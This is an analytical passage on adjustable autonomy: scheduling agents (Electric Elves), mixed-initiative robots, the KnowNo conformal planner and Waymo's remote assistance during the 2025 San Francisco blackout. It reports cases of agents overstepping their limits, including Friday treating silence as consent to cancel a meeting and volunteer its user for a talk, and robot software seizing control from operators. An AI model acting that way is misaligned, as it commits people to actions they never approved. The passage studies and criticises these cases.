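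The enormous losses come from the assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, and no real meeting could involve losses that large. The other columns are more informative. They show that asking first is worth far more than acting alone when the user is in the office, but adds nothing for a large meeting when the user is away.

As the penalty for postponing increased, the number of questions unexpectedly rose and then fell. When the penalty was low, the agent could postpone without much risk, and when it was very high, the agent could confidently rule postponement out. It asked most often in between, where it was least sure what to do.

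Users could also set limits that overrode the calculation. Some forbade their agents to move a meeting to lunchtime, and others required them to ask in certain situations. If a user's rules forbade every action in some state, the agent had to avoid any step that might lead there. Ten rules collected from all the users eliminated 1,180 of the 2,760 states in one version of the model. These limits resemble Gillespie's authorised power in reverse, because Friday could do anything its user hadn't forbidden.

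### Seven months of meetings

Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and it ran day and night. The agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. About half of most users' meetings were delayed, counting regular meetings cancelled because of travel. The agents usually made at least half of these delays on their own. Members of the group sent each other very few emails about late meetings, because the agents sent the notices.

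The agents also ran auctions to choose speakers for research meetings. Each agent could bid by stating whether its user was able and willing to speak. The agents chose the speaker in five of seven auctions, and a person chose in the other two because of unusual circumstances such as a first-time visitor. One winner's bid listed him as willing but not able to give the talk.

Conditions varied so little between auctions that the full decision process was unnecessary. The researchers replaced it with three lines of code that waited for a human choice and then acted. In tests on records of three past auctions, this code closed them within hours of the original times, although bidding could last for days.

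According to Scerri and colleagues, the agents never repeated the serious mistakes of the first version. Their remaining errors were typically small, such as asking a few minutes too early. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison in one research group, and some of the users had built the system. The new version also weighed costs, planned ahead and could postpone a meeting to wait for a reply, so the record doesn't show how much each change helped. The model assumes that users' answers are correct, which is more plausible for their own arrival times than for most questions that machines refer to people.

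The agents were convenient, but users lost some privacy because the agents posted their locations on a web page. Some users began to arrive a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and delayed the meeting. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) reviews what went wrong. The project was meant to study how software agents coordinate, and the problems of autonomy, privacy and office etiquette were unexpected.

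The model also treats each decision separately, although a user who is asked many questions will take longer to answer each one. Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004), in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, applied transfer-of-control strategies to many unmanned aircraft and a few people, where this simplification would matter more.

### When either side can take control

Friday planned when to hand over a decision and when to take it back. In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the machine can take control at any time. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, tested this with a robot that a person could either steer by joystick or send to a point on a map. Their software compared the robot's motion with what a path planner would have chosen, and could switch modes if the difference became too large.

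In the first experiment, 16 people guided a simulated robot through a maze. The researchers sometimes added noise to the robot's sensors and sometimes distracted the operator with puzzles. The task took an average of 374 seconds when either side could switch modes, compared with 418 when only the human could. The operators also reported a lower workload, 33 instead of 44 on a 100-point scale. One said that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful".

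However, the same people had done the human-only version seven months earlier, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The software also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run. Workload was lowest, at 29, when only the software could switch, perhaps because the operators no longer had to think about switching.

The advantage disappeared with a real robot. Twelve people searched part of a university building for stuffed animals that stood in for disaster victims. The search took 350 seconds on average when both the human and the software could switch control modes, 328 when only the human could, and 366 with the joystick alone. The first average did not differ significantly from either of the others. Chiou and colleagues blame conflicts over control. If an operator drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, the software classified the detour as poor driving and took over.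 Runs with more software interventions also tended to take longer.

To help the software detect what the operator was trying to do, Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, added a webcam that tracked the operator's head and a program that inferred where the operator was heading. If the operator looked away while driving, the software took control. If the operator was watching the screen and seemed to be exploring, it left the operator in charge.

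In a simulation with 13 people, this reduced conflicts, as counted by the experimenters, from 9.9 to 4.8 per run. Collisions fell from 1.23 to 0.23 per run. The paper calls this drop significant but prints a p-value of 0.23, which would not be significant. This is probably a misprint, since the test statistic corresponds to about 0.023. The runs were not significantly faster, so the gain was in safety and smoother cooperation.

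Panagopoulos and colleagues also mention an earlier scheme by Owan and others, in which control transfers only if the other side agrees. This should prevent such conflicts, but it requires both parties to be able to respond, which the unconscious F-16 pilot could not do.

### Silence and consent

People may not answer a question because they haven't seen it, are busy, or are still thinking. None of these is permission, but Friday's five-minute limit had the same effect as a yes when Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's meeting and when Tambe's agent volunteered him for a talk.

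A defender of transfer-of-control strategies could reply that the later model doesn't count silence as agreement. When time runs out, the agent acts because waiting longer would do more harm than deciding itself, even if its decision may be worse than the user's. That justifies telling colleagues in a meeting room to start without someone, but it doesn't justify volunteering that person for a presentation. Even if the agent can predict with 99% accuracy that the person would say yes, they haven't agreed to do the work.

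The model can penalize acting without permission, but a penalty only delays the action. In the worked example, an extra penalty of 10 for deciding without the human would move the takeover from 10 minutes to 20. To prevent the action, someone has to forbid it outright, as Friday's users could. But a user who never opened the settings hadn't agreed to everything they left unforbidden. A stricter design would let the agent act after silence only if the user had approved that response in advance, although more questions would then remain unanswered.

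What the agent does when the user doesn't respond also matters. Postponing a meeting usually leaves the user free to attend, while cancelling it does not. But postponing also affects colleagues, who haven't been consulted. Scerri and colleagues list the final system's strategy for six situations, and in four of them the agent postponed the meeting twice before asking its own user. They suggest that future agents could make reversible decisions and let the user undo them, but this helps only if the user finds out in time.

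Records should also distinguish approvals from missing replies. By the estimate above, 92% of the questions sent to a handheld would still be unanswered after five minutes. If the system recorded these as approvals, users would appear to have almost always agreed with their agents, even if they had never seen most of the questions.

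## The KnowNo robot planner and when it asks for help

Friday's calculation compared the user's decision with the agent's own, so it needed an estimate of how often the agent would be wrong. Language models tend to overrate their own accuracy, so a robot that plans with one needs another way to tell when to ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner called KnowNo, which measures the score a model gives the right answer on each of a few hundred sample tasks and uses the results to decide when to ask a question.

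In KnowNo, a language model chooses the robot's next step, software below it turns the step into movements, and a person above it answers questions. In one example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The instruction doesn't specify which, and the metal bowl could start a fire.

### Planning as a multiple-choice question

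Language models tend to assign lower probabilities to longer sentences, so these probabilities are a poor way to compare plans. KnowNo instead turns the plan into a multiple-choice question. The model first writes four different next steps, labeled A to D, and the software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter, and the probability it assigns to each letter becomes that option's score.

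These scores may still be badly wrong. A model might give 0.9 to steps that are right only 60% of the time. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect N tasks like those the robot will face, and have a person mark the right option in each.
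2. For each task, calculate 1 minus the model's score for the right option. A high number means that the model gave the right option little credit.
3. Choose the permitted error rate ε. Sort the N numbers from smallest to largest, and take the one at position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
4. In a new task, keep every option with a score of at least 1 − q.
5. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask the person to choose.

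Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration tasks. With a permitted error rate of 15%, the position is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341. If the 341st smallest number is 0.72, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.28 (1 − 0.72). In the microwave task, the model might give 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.31 to the metal bowl, 0.09 and 0.05 to two other steps, and almost nothing to option E. Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the plastic bowl had scored 0.70 and the metal bowl 0.16, the robot would have used the plastic bowl without asking.

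The method guarantees that

P(the set contains the right option) ≥ 1 − ε

The proof relies on the new task coming from the same source as the calibration tasks. Its number is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking, so the probability that it is among the lowest 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%. Whenever it is, the right option passes the threshold, and the robot either carries it out or offers it to the person, who is supposed to choose it.

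This proof applies even to a poor model. If a model gives the right options low scores during calibration, the threshold falls and more options pass. The success rate holds, but the robot asks for help more often.

The 85% is an average over all the sets of 400 calibration tasks that someone might have collected, and about one set in a hundred would lead to a rate below 81%. Ren and colleagues therefore use a stricter threshold, so that 99% of calibration sets give at least the chosen rate. With 400 tasks, the threshold is roughly the 357th smallest number instead of the 341st, so the robot asks more questions.

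### Tasks with several steps

If a task has three independent steps and each set contains the right option 85% of the time, all three sets contain it in only about 61% of tasks. In practice, the steps aren't independent, because each action changes what the robot sees next.

KnowNo solves this by calibrating on whole tasks. It assigns each calibration task the lowest score that the model gave to any of the task's correct steps. If the correct steps scored 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the task's score is 0.3. The resulting threshold is low enough for every correct step to pass in 85% of tasks. But the robot uses this threshold at every step, so one step that is often difficult for the model can make the robot ask for help with easy ones.

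Some tasks have more than one right answer. If someone asks for a soda and there is a Coke and a Sprite on the table, either may be fine. The guarantee still holds, because the set only has to contain one acceptable option. However, if both drinks pass the threshold, the robot asks a needless question.

If the model's scores are accurate probabilities, KnowNo produces the smallest possible sets of options on average, but this doesn't necessarily minimise the number of questions the operator must answer. Two sets of two options require two questions in total, while a set of one and a set of three have the same average size but require only one. Ren and colleagues suggest minimising the number of questions as future work.

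### The 2023 experiments

The first tests used a simulated robot arm that moved coloured blocks and bowls. Some instructions were vague about the object (a "receptacle"), others about the number ("a few blocks") or the place ("next to the green bowl", when the person wanted a particular side). The target success rate was 85%, and each method had 200 trials per type of instruction.

Simple Set, the main method compared with KnowNo, adds options from the highest score down until their total score exceeds the target success rate. This would work if the scores were accurate probabilities. Other methods ran the model 20 times and counted its answers, prompted it to list the plausible options, or prompted it to state whether it was certain. KnowNo came closest to the target overall. At some success rates it needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set, with the largest reductions on the most ambiguous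 instructions.

Two experiments with real robots followed. In one, an arm sorted three toy food items according to the preferences of a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit but not doughnuts. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen put things in drawers, bins or the microwave. The researchers adjusted Simple Set so that it would produce as many correct plans as KnowNo, and then compared how much help the two needed:

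| Experiment | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Office kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | Never |

KnowNo needed less help than Simple Set for the same share of correct plans, but it still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting tasks. It failed to complete about a quarter of them, as the 75% target allowed. In the kitchen, it completed only 76% of tasks despite a target of 85%, because the guarantee covers the plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the language model describes every relevant object. If the camera software misses the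 plastic bowl, KnowNo can't detect that the instruction is ambiguous.

The language model in these experiments was Google's PaLM 2. The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the kitchen tasks, without running the robot. The share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the robot would have asked for help in 86% of tasks instead of 67%. GPT-3.5 tended to favour options D and E, and the method compensated by asking more questions. The main effect of a worse model on an operator would therefore be more requests for help.

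### Successors of 2025 and 2026

The language model can be trained so that the robot asks fewer questions. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma3-1B, to guide a robot through a simulated grid of keys, balls and boxes. Their training repeatedly recalculates the conformal threshold. When the right action passes the threshold, the training penalises the model if a wrong one also passes.

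Before fine-tuning, the model was so often confidently wrong that the robot had to ask at every step. Ordinary fine-tuning brought this down to 12.7% of steps at a target of 95%, and the new method to 9.7%. The gain depended on the target:

| Target | Steps with a question, ordinary training | Steps with a question, CoFineLLM | Missions without any question, CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 92.2% |
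| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 38.3% |

Raising the target from 85% to 96% makes the robot ask about 13 times as often. Both training methods exceeded all these targets, so some of the questions weren't needed to meet them. The results can't be compared directly with those from the 2023 kitchen, where the instructions were ambiguous. Here the robot had a clear goal and six possible actions, and most of the improvement came from teaching the model the task.

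Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Such a network doesn't produce a short list of options for a person to choose from. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a separate program that uses the uncertainty in the network's successive outputs to recognise when the robot needs help. The paper uses conformal prediction mainly as a baseline and calls for methods designed for long sequences of actions.

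*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) describes R2-VLA, a system that keeps a statistical guarantee but obtains it differently. R2-VLA learns to predict how far the robot's next movement will differ from an expert's. If the predicted difference is above a threshold, the expert supplies the movement. The researchers choose the threshold by running complete tasks with each candidate and counting the failures. They can't calculate the number of failures from one set of recordings, because each movement the expert supplies changes what happens next.

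A candidate threshold passes only if it produces so few failures that the result would be very unlikely at the maximum permitted failure rate. Suppose the user permits 10% failures, and the researchers test ten thresholds on 100 tasks each and accept a 5% risk of approving any bad one. Each threshold must then pass at the 0.5% level, which allows at most two failures in 100 tasks. This safety margin probably makes the robot ask more questions than a 10% failure rate requires.

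In simulated tasks, R2-VLA raised the average success rate by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over the same kind of model without the option to ask for help. Some of that gain comes from the expert's own movements. The system met its target in most settings but not all. It can also store the expert's corrections as examples for later tasks.

Asking for help doesn't always solve the problem. A person can explain which bowl they meant, but their answer won't help a robot that can't grip either bowl. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists work that separates ambiguity from difficulty for this reason. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) describes a robot that asks for clarification when the problem is ambiguity and uses further training when it is difficulty. The method's guarantee assumes that the robot correctly predicts the results of its actions.

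Without such methods, current planners often fail to ask. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 6,069 instructions that a robot should question or decline, based on photographs of real scenes, such as a request for a rubber duck when there is none or a request to put a keyboard inside a cup. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best but questioned or declined only 39.0% of them, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, a model designed for robots, only 16.5%. Better prompts raised the robotics model's rate to 93.6%. However, a planner that refused every instruction would score 100% on this test, so the improvement doesn't show whether the planner could still recognise a sound instruction.

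### A robot that checks its own predictions

KnowNo asks for help before a step and assumes the robot can carry it out. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, studied how a robot can detect that a plan has stopped working. Their wheeled robot simulates its route ten times before it sets off and reports how confident it is of arriving within a time limit. A human supervisor can then either let it drive or take over the controls.

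During the drive, the robot compares its position with the simulated one every second and calculates a surprise index, which is the probability of a position at least as unlikely as the one observed. The index is close to 1 if everything is going as expected and close to 0 if something is wrong. Suppose the simulations put the robot 5 metres along its route, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The index is 0.32 if the robot has covered 4 metres and about 0.046 if it has covered only 3. With a threshold of 0.05, the second case triggers a new set of simulations and a new report to the supervisor.

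The researchers tested the index in three situations, with 20 runs of each in simulation and 20 with a real robot:

| Situation | Average index in simulation | Average index with the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| The robot knew about the rough ground | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground it didn't know about | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| An obstacle it didn't know about | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The index fell as intended, but much less for real sandbags than for simulated rough ground. A threshold that works well in simulation could therefore miss real trouble.

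Checking the index took 0.003 seconds on average, while a full assessment took about 46 seconds. In the simulated tests, the robot was supposed to complete its drive in 60 seconds, so it could not reassess its chances continuously without spending most of its time on simulations. A higher threshold made its reported confidence more accurate but triggered more full assessments.

In ten demonstrations, the researchers put a cardboard box in the robot's path. The robot stopped, reassessed its chances and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor steered it around the box and returned control, after which the robot reported "very good confidence" and finished the route. The demonstrations show that the system works from end to end, but the supervisor was the paper's first author, who knew what the reports meant. The researchers had also prevented the robot from planning its own way around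 obstacles, so it was certain to need help.

KnowNo and the surprise index detect different problems. KnowNo's calibration doesn't cover a box that appears after the robot has chosen a step. The surprise index would stay high while a robot carried the metal bowl to the microwave along the expected route.

### What the average conceals

The 85% guarantee applies to all tasks taken together, so a robot can meet it and still fail at most of the dangerous ones. Suppose 90% of its tasks are harmless and 10% are dangerous. If it gets 8% of the harmless tasks and 78% of the dangerous ones wrong, its overall error rate is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 78% = 15%, the rate the user permitted.

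The guarantee also lapses if the tasks change. A robot calibrated in an office kitchen may meet unfamiliar objects in a family home, and its threshold will then be based on the wrong cases. It may still perform well. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros calibrated their planner on keys and boxes, then tested it on 80 tasks with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. It produced correct plans in 98.1% of them, above the 95% target. But the new tasks had the same structure as the old ones, and no theorem ensures a similar result elsewhere. Collecting new cases is at least fairly quick, since labelling 400 took Ren and colleagues about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

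### When the person answers wrongly

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person always chooses the right option if it is in the set and stops the robot if it isn't. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. The robot asked for help in 67% of the tasks in the kitchen experiment, so if people had answered one question in ten wrongly, the share of correct plans could have fallen from 87% to about 80%.

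The second half of the assumption is probably weaker. When the right step is missing from the list, the person has to reject every step the robot proposes, and automation bias and approval fatigue both make that less likely.

The wording of the question matters too. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) notes that KnowNo isn't designed to make its questions easy to answer. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) says that earlier research has not examined how people with different knowledge of the scene or the robot respond to the same request. For example, someone in the kitchen can see which bowl is metal, but a remote operator watching blurred video may have to guess.

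Learning to defer is a family of methods that drop the assumption that the human is always right. The machine trains on tasks for which it has both the right answer and a person's answer, and learns to hand over those that the person is more likely to get right. If a robot picks the right cable 70% of the time and its operator only 60%, the robot should choose, even though it is quite uncertain. KnowNo might well ask for help here, because its rule uses only the model's scores. But learning to defer needs a record of the operator's mistakes, which may no longer apply when the operator is tired or someone else takes over.

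### Grave actions and confident robots

If the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to the metal bowl, no other option can reach the threshold of 0.28, and the robot puts the bowl in the microwave without asking. KnowNo counts this as one error, the same as putting a drink in the wrong drawer. The referral rule that multiplies the chance of an error by the harm it would do would treat the two cases differently.

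A designer could calibrate dangerous tasks separately and permit an error rate of only 1% for them. But guaranteeing that rate with the 99% confidence that Ren and colleagues use would require at least 459 dangerous tasks for calibration. With exactly 459, the threshold would have to be low enough to include the right option in every one of them, so a single task that the model badly misjudged could make the robot ask for help almost every time.

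A fixed limit, like Gillespie's authorised power, needs no such data, but a robot that had to ask before switching on anything that produces heat would ask every time it microwaved a bowl, even a plastic one. A second model could check each action before the robot carries it out, as in some coding agents, but that model can also be confidently wrong.

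## Waymo's remote assistance and the San Francisco power cut

KnowNo's kitchen robot had one person to help it. Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, has thousands of robotaxis and a few dozen people to respond to their requests for help, so a car may have to wait while staff help others. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led many of the cars to send requests at about the same time, and some stood in the street until they received a response.

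### How a car asks for help

Ryan McNamara, who runs Waymo's operations, described the remote assistance system in a letter to Senator Edward Markey in February 2026. Nobody continuously watches the cars. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, which the system passes to an available assistant whom Waymo has certified for that kind of question. The assistant may simply have to say whether the cabin is empty or clean, or, in harder cases, may suggest a path around an obstacle. On average, the answer arrives within seconds, and the assistant is then available to help any other car.

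McNamara's letter gives few details of what the assistant sees. Zoox, a rival with a similar system, told Markey that its assistants can see and hear what the car does and view its planned actions.

Waymo's car keeps driving itself while it waits for a remote assistant's answer, and it may reject that answer. In one of McNamara's examples, an assistant suggested a route, but the car waited because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that route. Assistants can't steer or brake the car. Waymo has built one tool that comes close to remote driving. Specially trained staff could use it to move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 Waymo had used it only in training. Tesla's operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven companies' answers to the senator.

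In Gillespie's hierarchy, a machine refers a decision to someone with more authority. Waymo's remote assistants have no authority over the car and only supply information, so the car makes the final decision.

This protects passengers from only some bad advice. Markey's office cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The car can reject a path that runs through a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist, but it has much less basis for rejecting an answer when it requested help because its sensor data was unclear.

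### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). In February 2026 those vehicles provided more than 400,000 rides a week. About half of the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. The American staff include the Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, talks to police and passengers, and arranges towing.

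Markey's office objects that the assistants in the Philippines need only a Philippine driving licence, and that their connection is slower. A message typically takes 0.25 seconds to travel one way between a car and the Philippines, compared with 0.15 seconds for the American centres. The extra tenth of a second could matter to someone steering a car remotely, but it matters much less when the assistant needs several seconds to read the question and choose an answer, and hardly at all if the question has already waited for minutes. The objection about licences seems stronger, since someone who learned to drive under other traffic rules may misjudge an American road, although Waymo trains these assistants in the rules that apply there.

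All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often humans help their cars, and Waymo called the figure a trade secret. The published numbers allow a wide range of estimates. If every answer took 30 seconds and all 70 assistants worked without a pause, they could give about 1.4 million answers a week. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, so this would be one answer every three miles. If the assistants were busy only 1% of the time, it would be one every 280 miles. Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to investigate remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

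McNamara discloses that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help themselves before an assistant answers. Many of these requests are therefore unnecessary, or at least premature. They do little harm when assistants are free, but during a rush they may delay more urgent requests unless the cars withdraw them in time.

### The evening of 20 December

The power cut began with a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E. It affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it should proceed. Three days later, Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it had introduced these checks out of caution when it had fewer cars.

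A car that requested confirmation waited until it got a reply. It could stay stopped even if the assistant approved, but it would not cross without approval, so the claim that authority stays with the machine needs qualifying. This matches level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts only if the human approves, except that here the computer also had a veto.

Waymo (2026) filed an hour-by-hour account with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the taxi service. The mayor's messages come from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

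| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Cars begin to meet dark signals and cross them without notable trouble |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts returning some cars to the depot because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 17:46 | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire |
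| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends rides |
| 20:24 | The chief executive replies that all the reported locations are clear |

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates how often cars waited for an assistant at a dark signal.

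People had to retrieve the remaining cars, of which there were at least 63, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a City Hall hearing in March 2026. The summary also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is almost certainly the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff also had trouble reaching Waymo by phone. One spent nearly an hour on hold, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had slowed its hotline for emergency crews.

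CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives a different explanation, that the 5G network failed and the cars lost contact with Waymo. Some cars may have lost contact, but Waymo's filing describes a flood of requests, which cars could not have sent without a working connection.

### Could 70 people have kept up?

Waymo hasn't disclosed how many assistants were working that evening or how long each answer took. If there were 70, all of them were free to help cars in San Francisco, and each answer took 30 seconds, they could have handled roughly 70 × 120 = 8,400 requests an hour.

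If 1,000 cars each met a dark signal every minute and asked for confirmation at one in five, they would send 12,000 requests an hour, and the backlog would at first grow by about 60 cars a minute.

The queue would eventually stop growing, because waiting cars don't reach any more signals. Once 300 cars had stopped, the other 700 would send 140 requests a minute, the most the assistants could answer. Under these assumptions, the queue would get close to that level in about 15 minutes. At any moment, 70 cars would be getting an answer and 230 would be waiting, and the average stop would last a little over two minutes. Even if a passenger could tolerate that delay, 300 stationary cars would also block other traffic and each other.

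These assumptions imply 60,000 crossings an hour, but Waymo's cars made just over 7,000 in the whole day. Even if the cars had made all of those crossings in a single hour and asked for help at each one, 70 available assistants who answered each request in 30 seconds should have kept up.

The assistants didn't keep up, so at least one of the assumptions about them was probably too generous. They serve every city where Waymo operates, and only some may have been certified for this kind of request. An intersection full of confused drivers may also take much longer than 30 seconds to judge, and a car may have sent more than one request at the same signal. The requests may also have been poorly sorted and assigned. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who writes for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, reports in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the industry often has inadequate systems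 for doing this when there are too many requests, which can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone.

### Why waits rise steeply near full load

A team of assistants copes with random variation much better than one person does, because someone is usually about to finish. But its waiting times also rise sharply as the spare capacity runs out. The standard queueing model gives the following average waits for 70 assistants, if requests arrive at random and answers vary in length around an average of 30 seconds:

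| Requests an hour | Share of time assistants are busy | Average wait before an assistant is free |
|---|---|---|
| 7,560 | 90% | 1 second |
| 7,980 | 95% | 5 seconds |
| 8,316 | 99% | 38 seconds |
| 8,392 | 99.9% | 7 minutes |

In the last step, an increase of less than 1% in requests makes the wait about 11 times as long. If 70 extra requests arrive together at 90% load, the assistants clear them in five minutes, because they can answer 14 more requests a minute than normally arrive. At 99% load they can answer only 1.4 more a minute, so clearing the extra requests takes 50 minutes, and another bunch has probably arrived by then.

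These are long-run averages, and a queue at 99.9% load would take many hours to settle. Above 100%, there is no stable average unless the cars stop sending new requests. A manager who looks only at the average wait could therefore see nothing wrong until shortly before the system fails. On the evening of the power cut, Waymo suspended rides about 55 minutes after the requests began to surge.

### How many cars one person can serve

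Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can serve. If a robot works alone for a time t_alone and then needs a person for a time t_help, the fan-out is:

fan-out = 1 + t_alone / t_help

A robot that works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of 10, because one operator can help nine other robots before the first one needs help again.

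Waymo's published figures amount to about 43 cars for each assistant on duty. If each answer takes 30 seconds, assistants can keep up only if each car goes at least 21 minutes between requests. The true ratio is probably lower, since some of the 3,000 cars are charging or under repair at any given time. Waymo treats the ratio as confidential and declined to give it at the March hearing.

In the hypothetical power cut, a car asks for help at one dark signal in five, so it drives alone for about five minutes between questions. The fan-out falls to 1 + 5 / 0.5 = 11, and 70 assistants can serve 770 cars. The other 230 are the cars left waiting in the earlier calculation. Waymo could serve all 1,000 with 91 assistants. If each car instead asked at one signal in ten, the fan-out would rise to 21 and the same 70 assistants could serve 1,470 cars. Halving the questions would therefore let Waymo serve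 more cars than hiring 21 people would, provided that the cars dropped only the questions they didn't need to ask.

The formula overestimates how many robots one operator can serve because it assumes that only one robot needs help at a time. In practice, a robot sometimes requests help while the operator is busy with another, and an operator who serves the full fan-out has no spare time to handle the overlap.

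### When every car has the same question

Waymo plans its staffing from past request rates, broken down by city and time of day, and from the trips and mileage it expects. This works well if cars need help for unrelated reasons. If each of 1,000 cars independently has a 5% chance of requesting help in a given minute, there will usually be between 36 and 64 requests. With more cars, the total varies less in percentage terms.

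A power cut can give all the cars in a district the same reason to ask for help at once, so several hundred requests can arrive in the same minute even if each car rarely asks. A bigger fleet makes the peak higher. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies self-driving car safety, made this criticism after the San Francisco power cut. "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem," he said, as quoted in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

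When questions are correlated, one answer may settle them all. Waymo has since built a system that marks a whole region as having a blackout. This gives its cars the reason the signals are dark, so they send fewer requests. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. A person can then answer one question about a district instead of hundreds about single crossings. In Gillespie's architecture, this would be a job for the task manager, which has access to all the tasks.

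But a shared answer can also be wrong for hundreds of cars at once. Power may return to some streets before others, or a police officer may be directing traffic at an intersection that the cars expect to be a four-way stop. Officers had to direct traffic at some of the dark signals during the December power cut.

The order in which assistants answer the cars also matters. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant might have to free one particular car before the cars behind it could use any advice. He suspects this is hard for a system that treats each car as independent. As in Wang and colleagues' model, the best order depends on the whole queue. Waymo told the hearing that it had introduced a kind of triage for operational problems.

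### What a waiting car should do

More decisive cars and better triage reduce the number of late answers, but some will still be late. According to *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the company's driverless trucks carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if an assistant doesn't respond. Waymo's cars can likewise keep driving and look for a place to pull over if they lose their connection. In December, however, some stayed at the intersection when the connection worked but the answer was slow.

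A car could follow a plan like those of the Electric Elves agents, asking first and moving somewhere harmless if no answer comes in time. This is difficult at a dark signal because the car may have to cross the intersection to get out of the way, though it might still be able to turn right or stop before the intersection. Stopping in the lane is a reasonable fail-safe for a single car on a quiet road, but it can be dangerous when dozens of cars do it in the same district and an ambulance needs to get through.

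Smith has campaigned for a minimum standard for the state a self-driving car must reach when it can't continue. He argues that a car which pauses in live traffic, in a way a human driver would not, may belong in the SAE's level 3 instead of level 4. A level 3 car relies on a human to take over, while a level 4 car must reach a safe state on its own. Reclassifying the cars wouldn't stop them from blocking roads, but it would make Waymo's dependence on its remote assistants harder to overlook.

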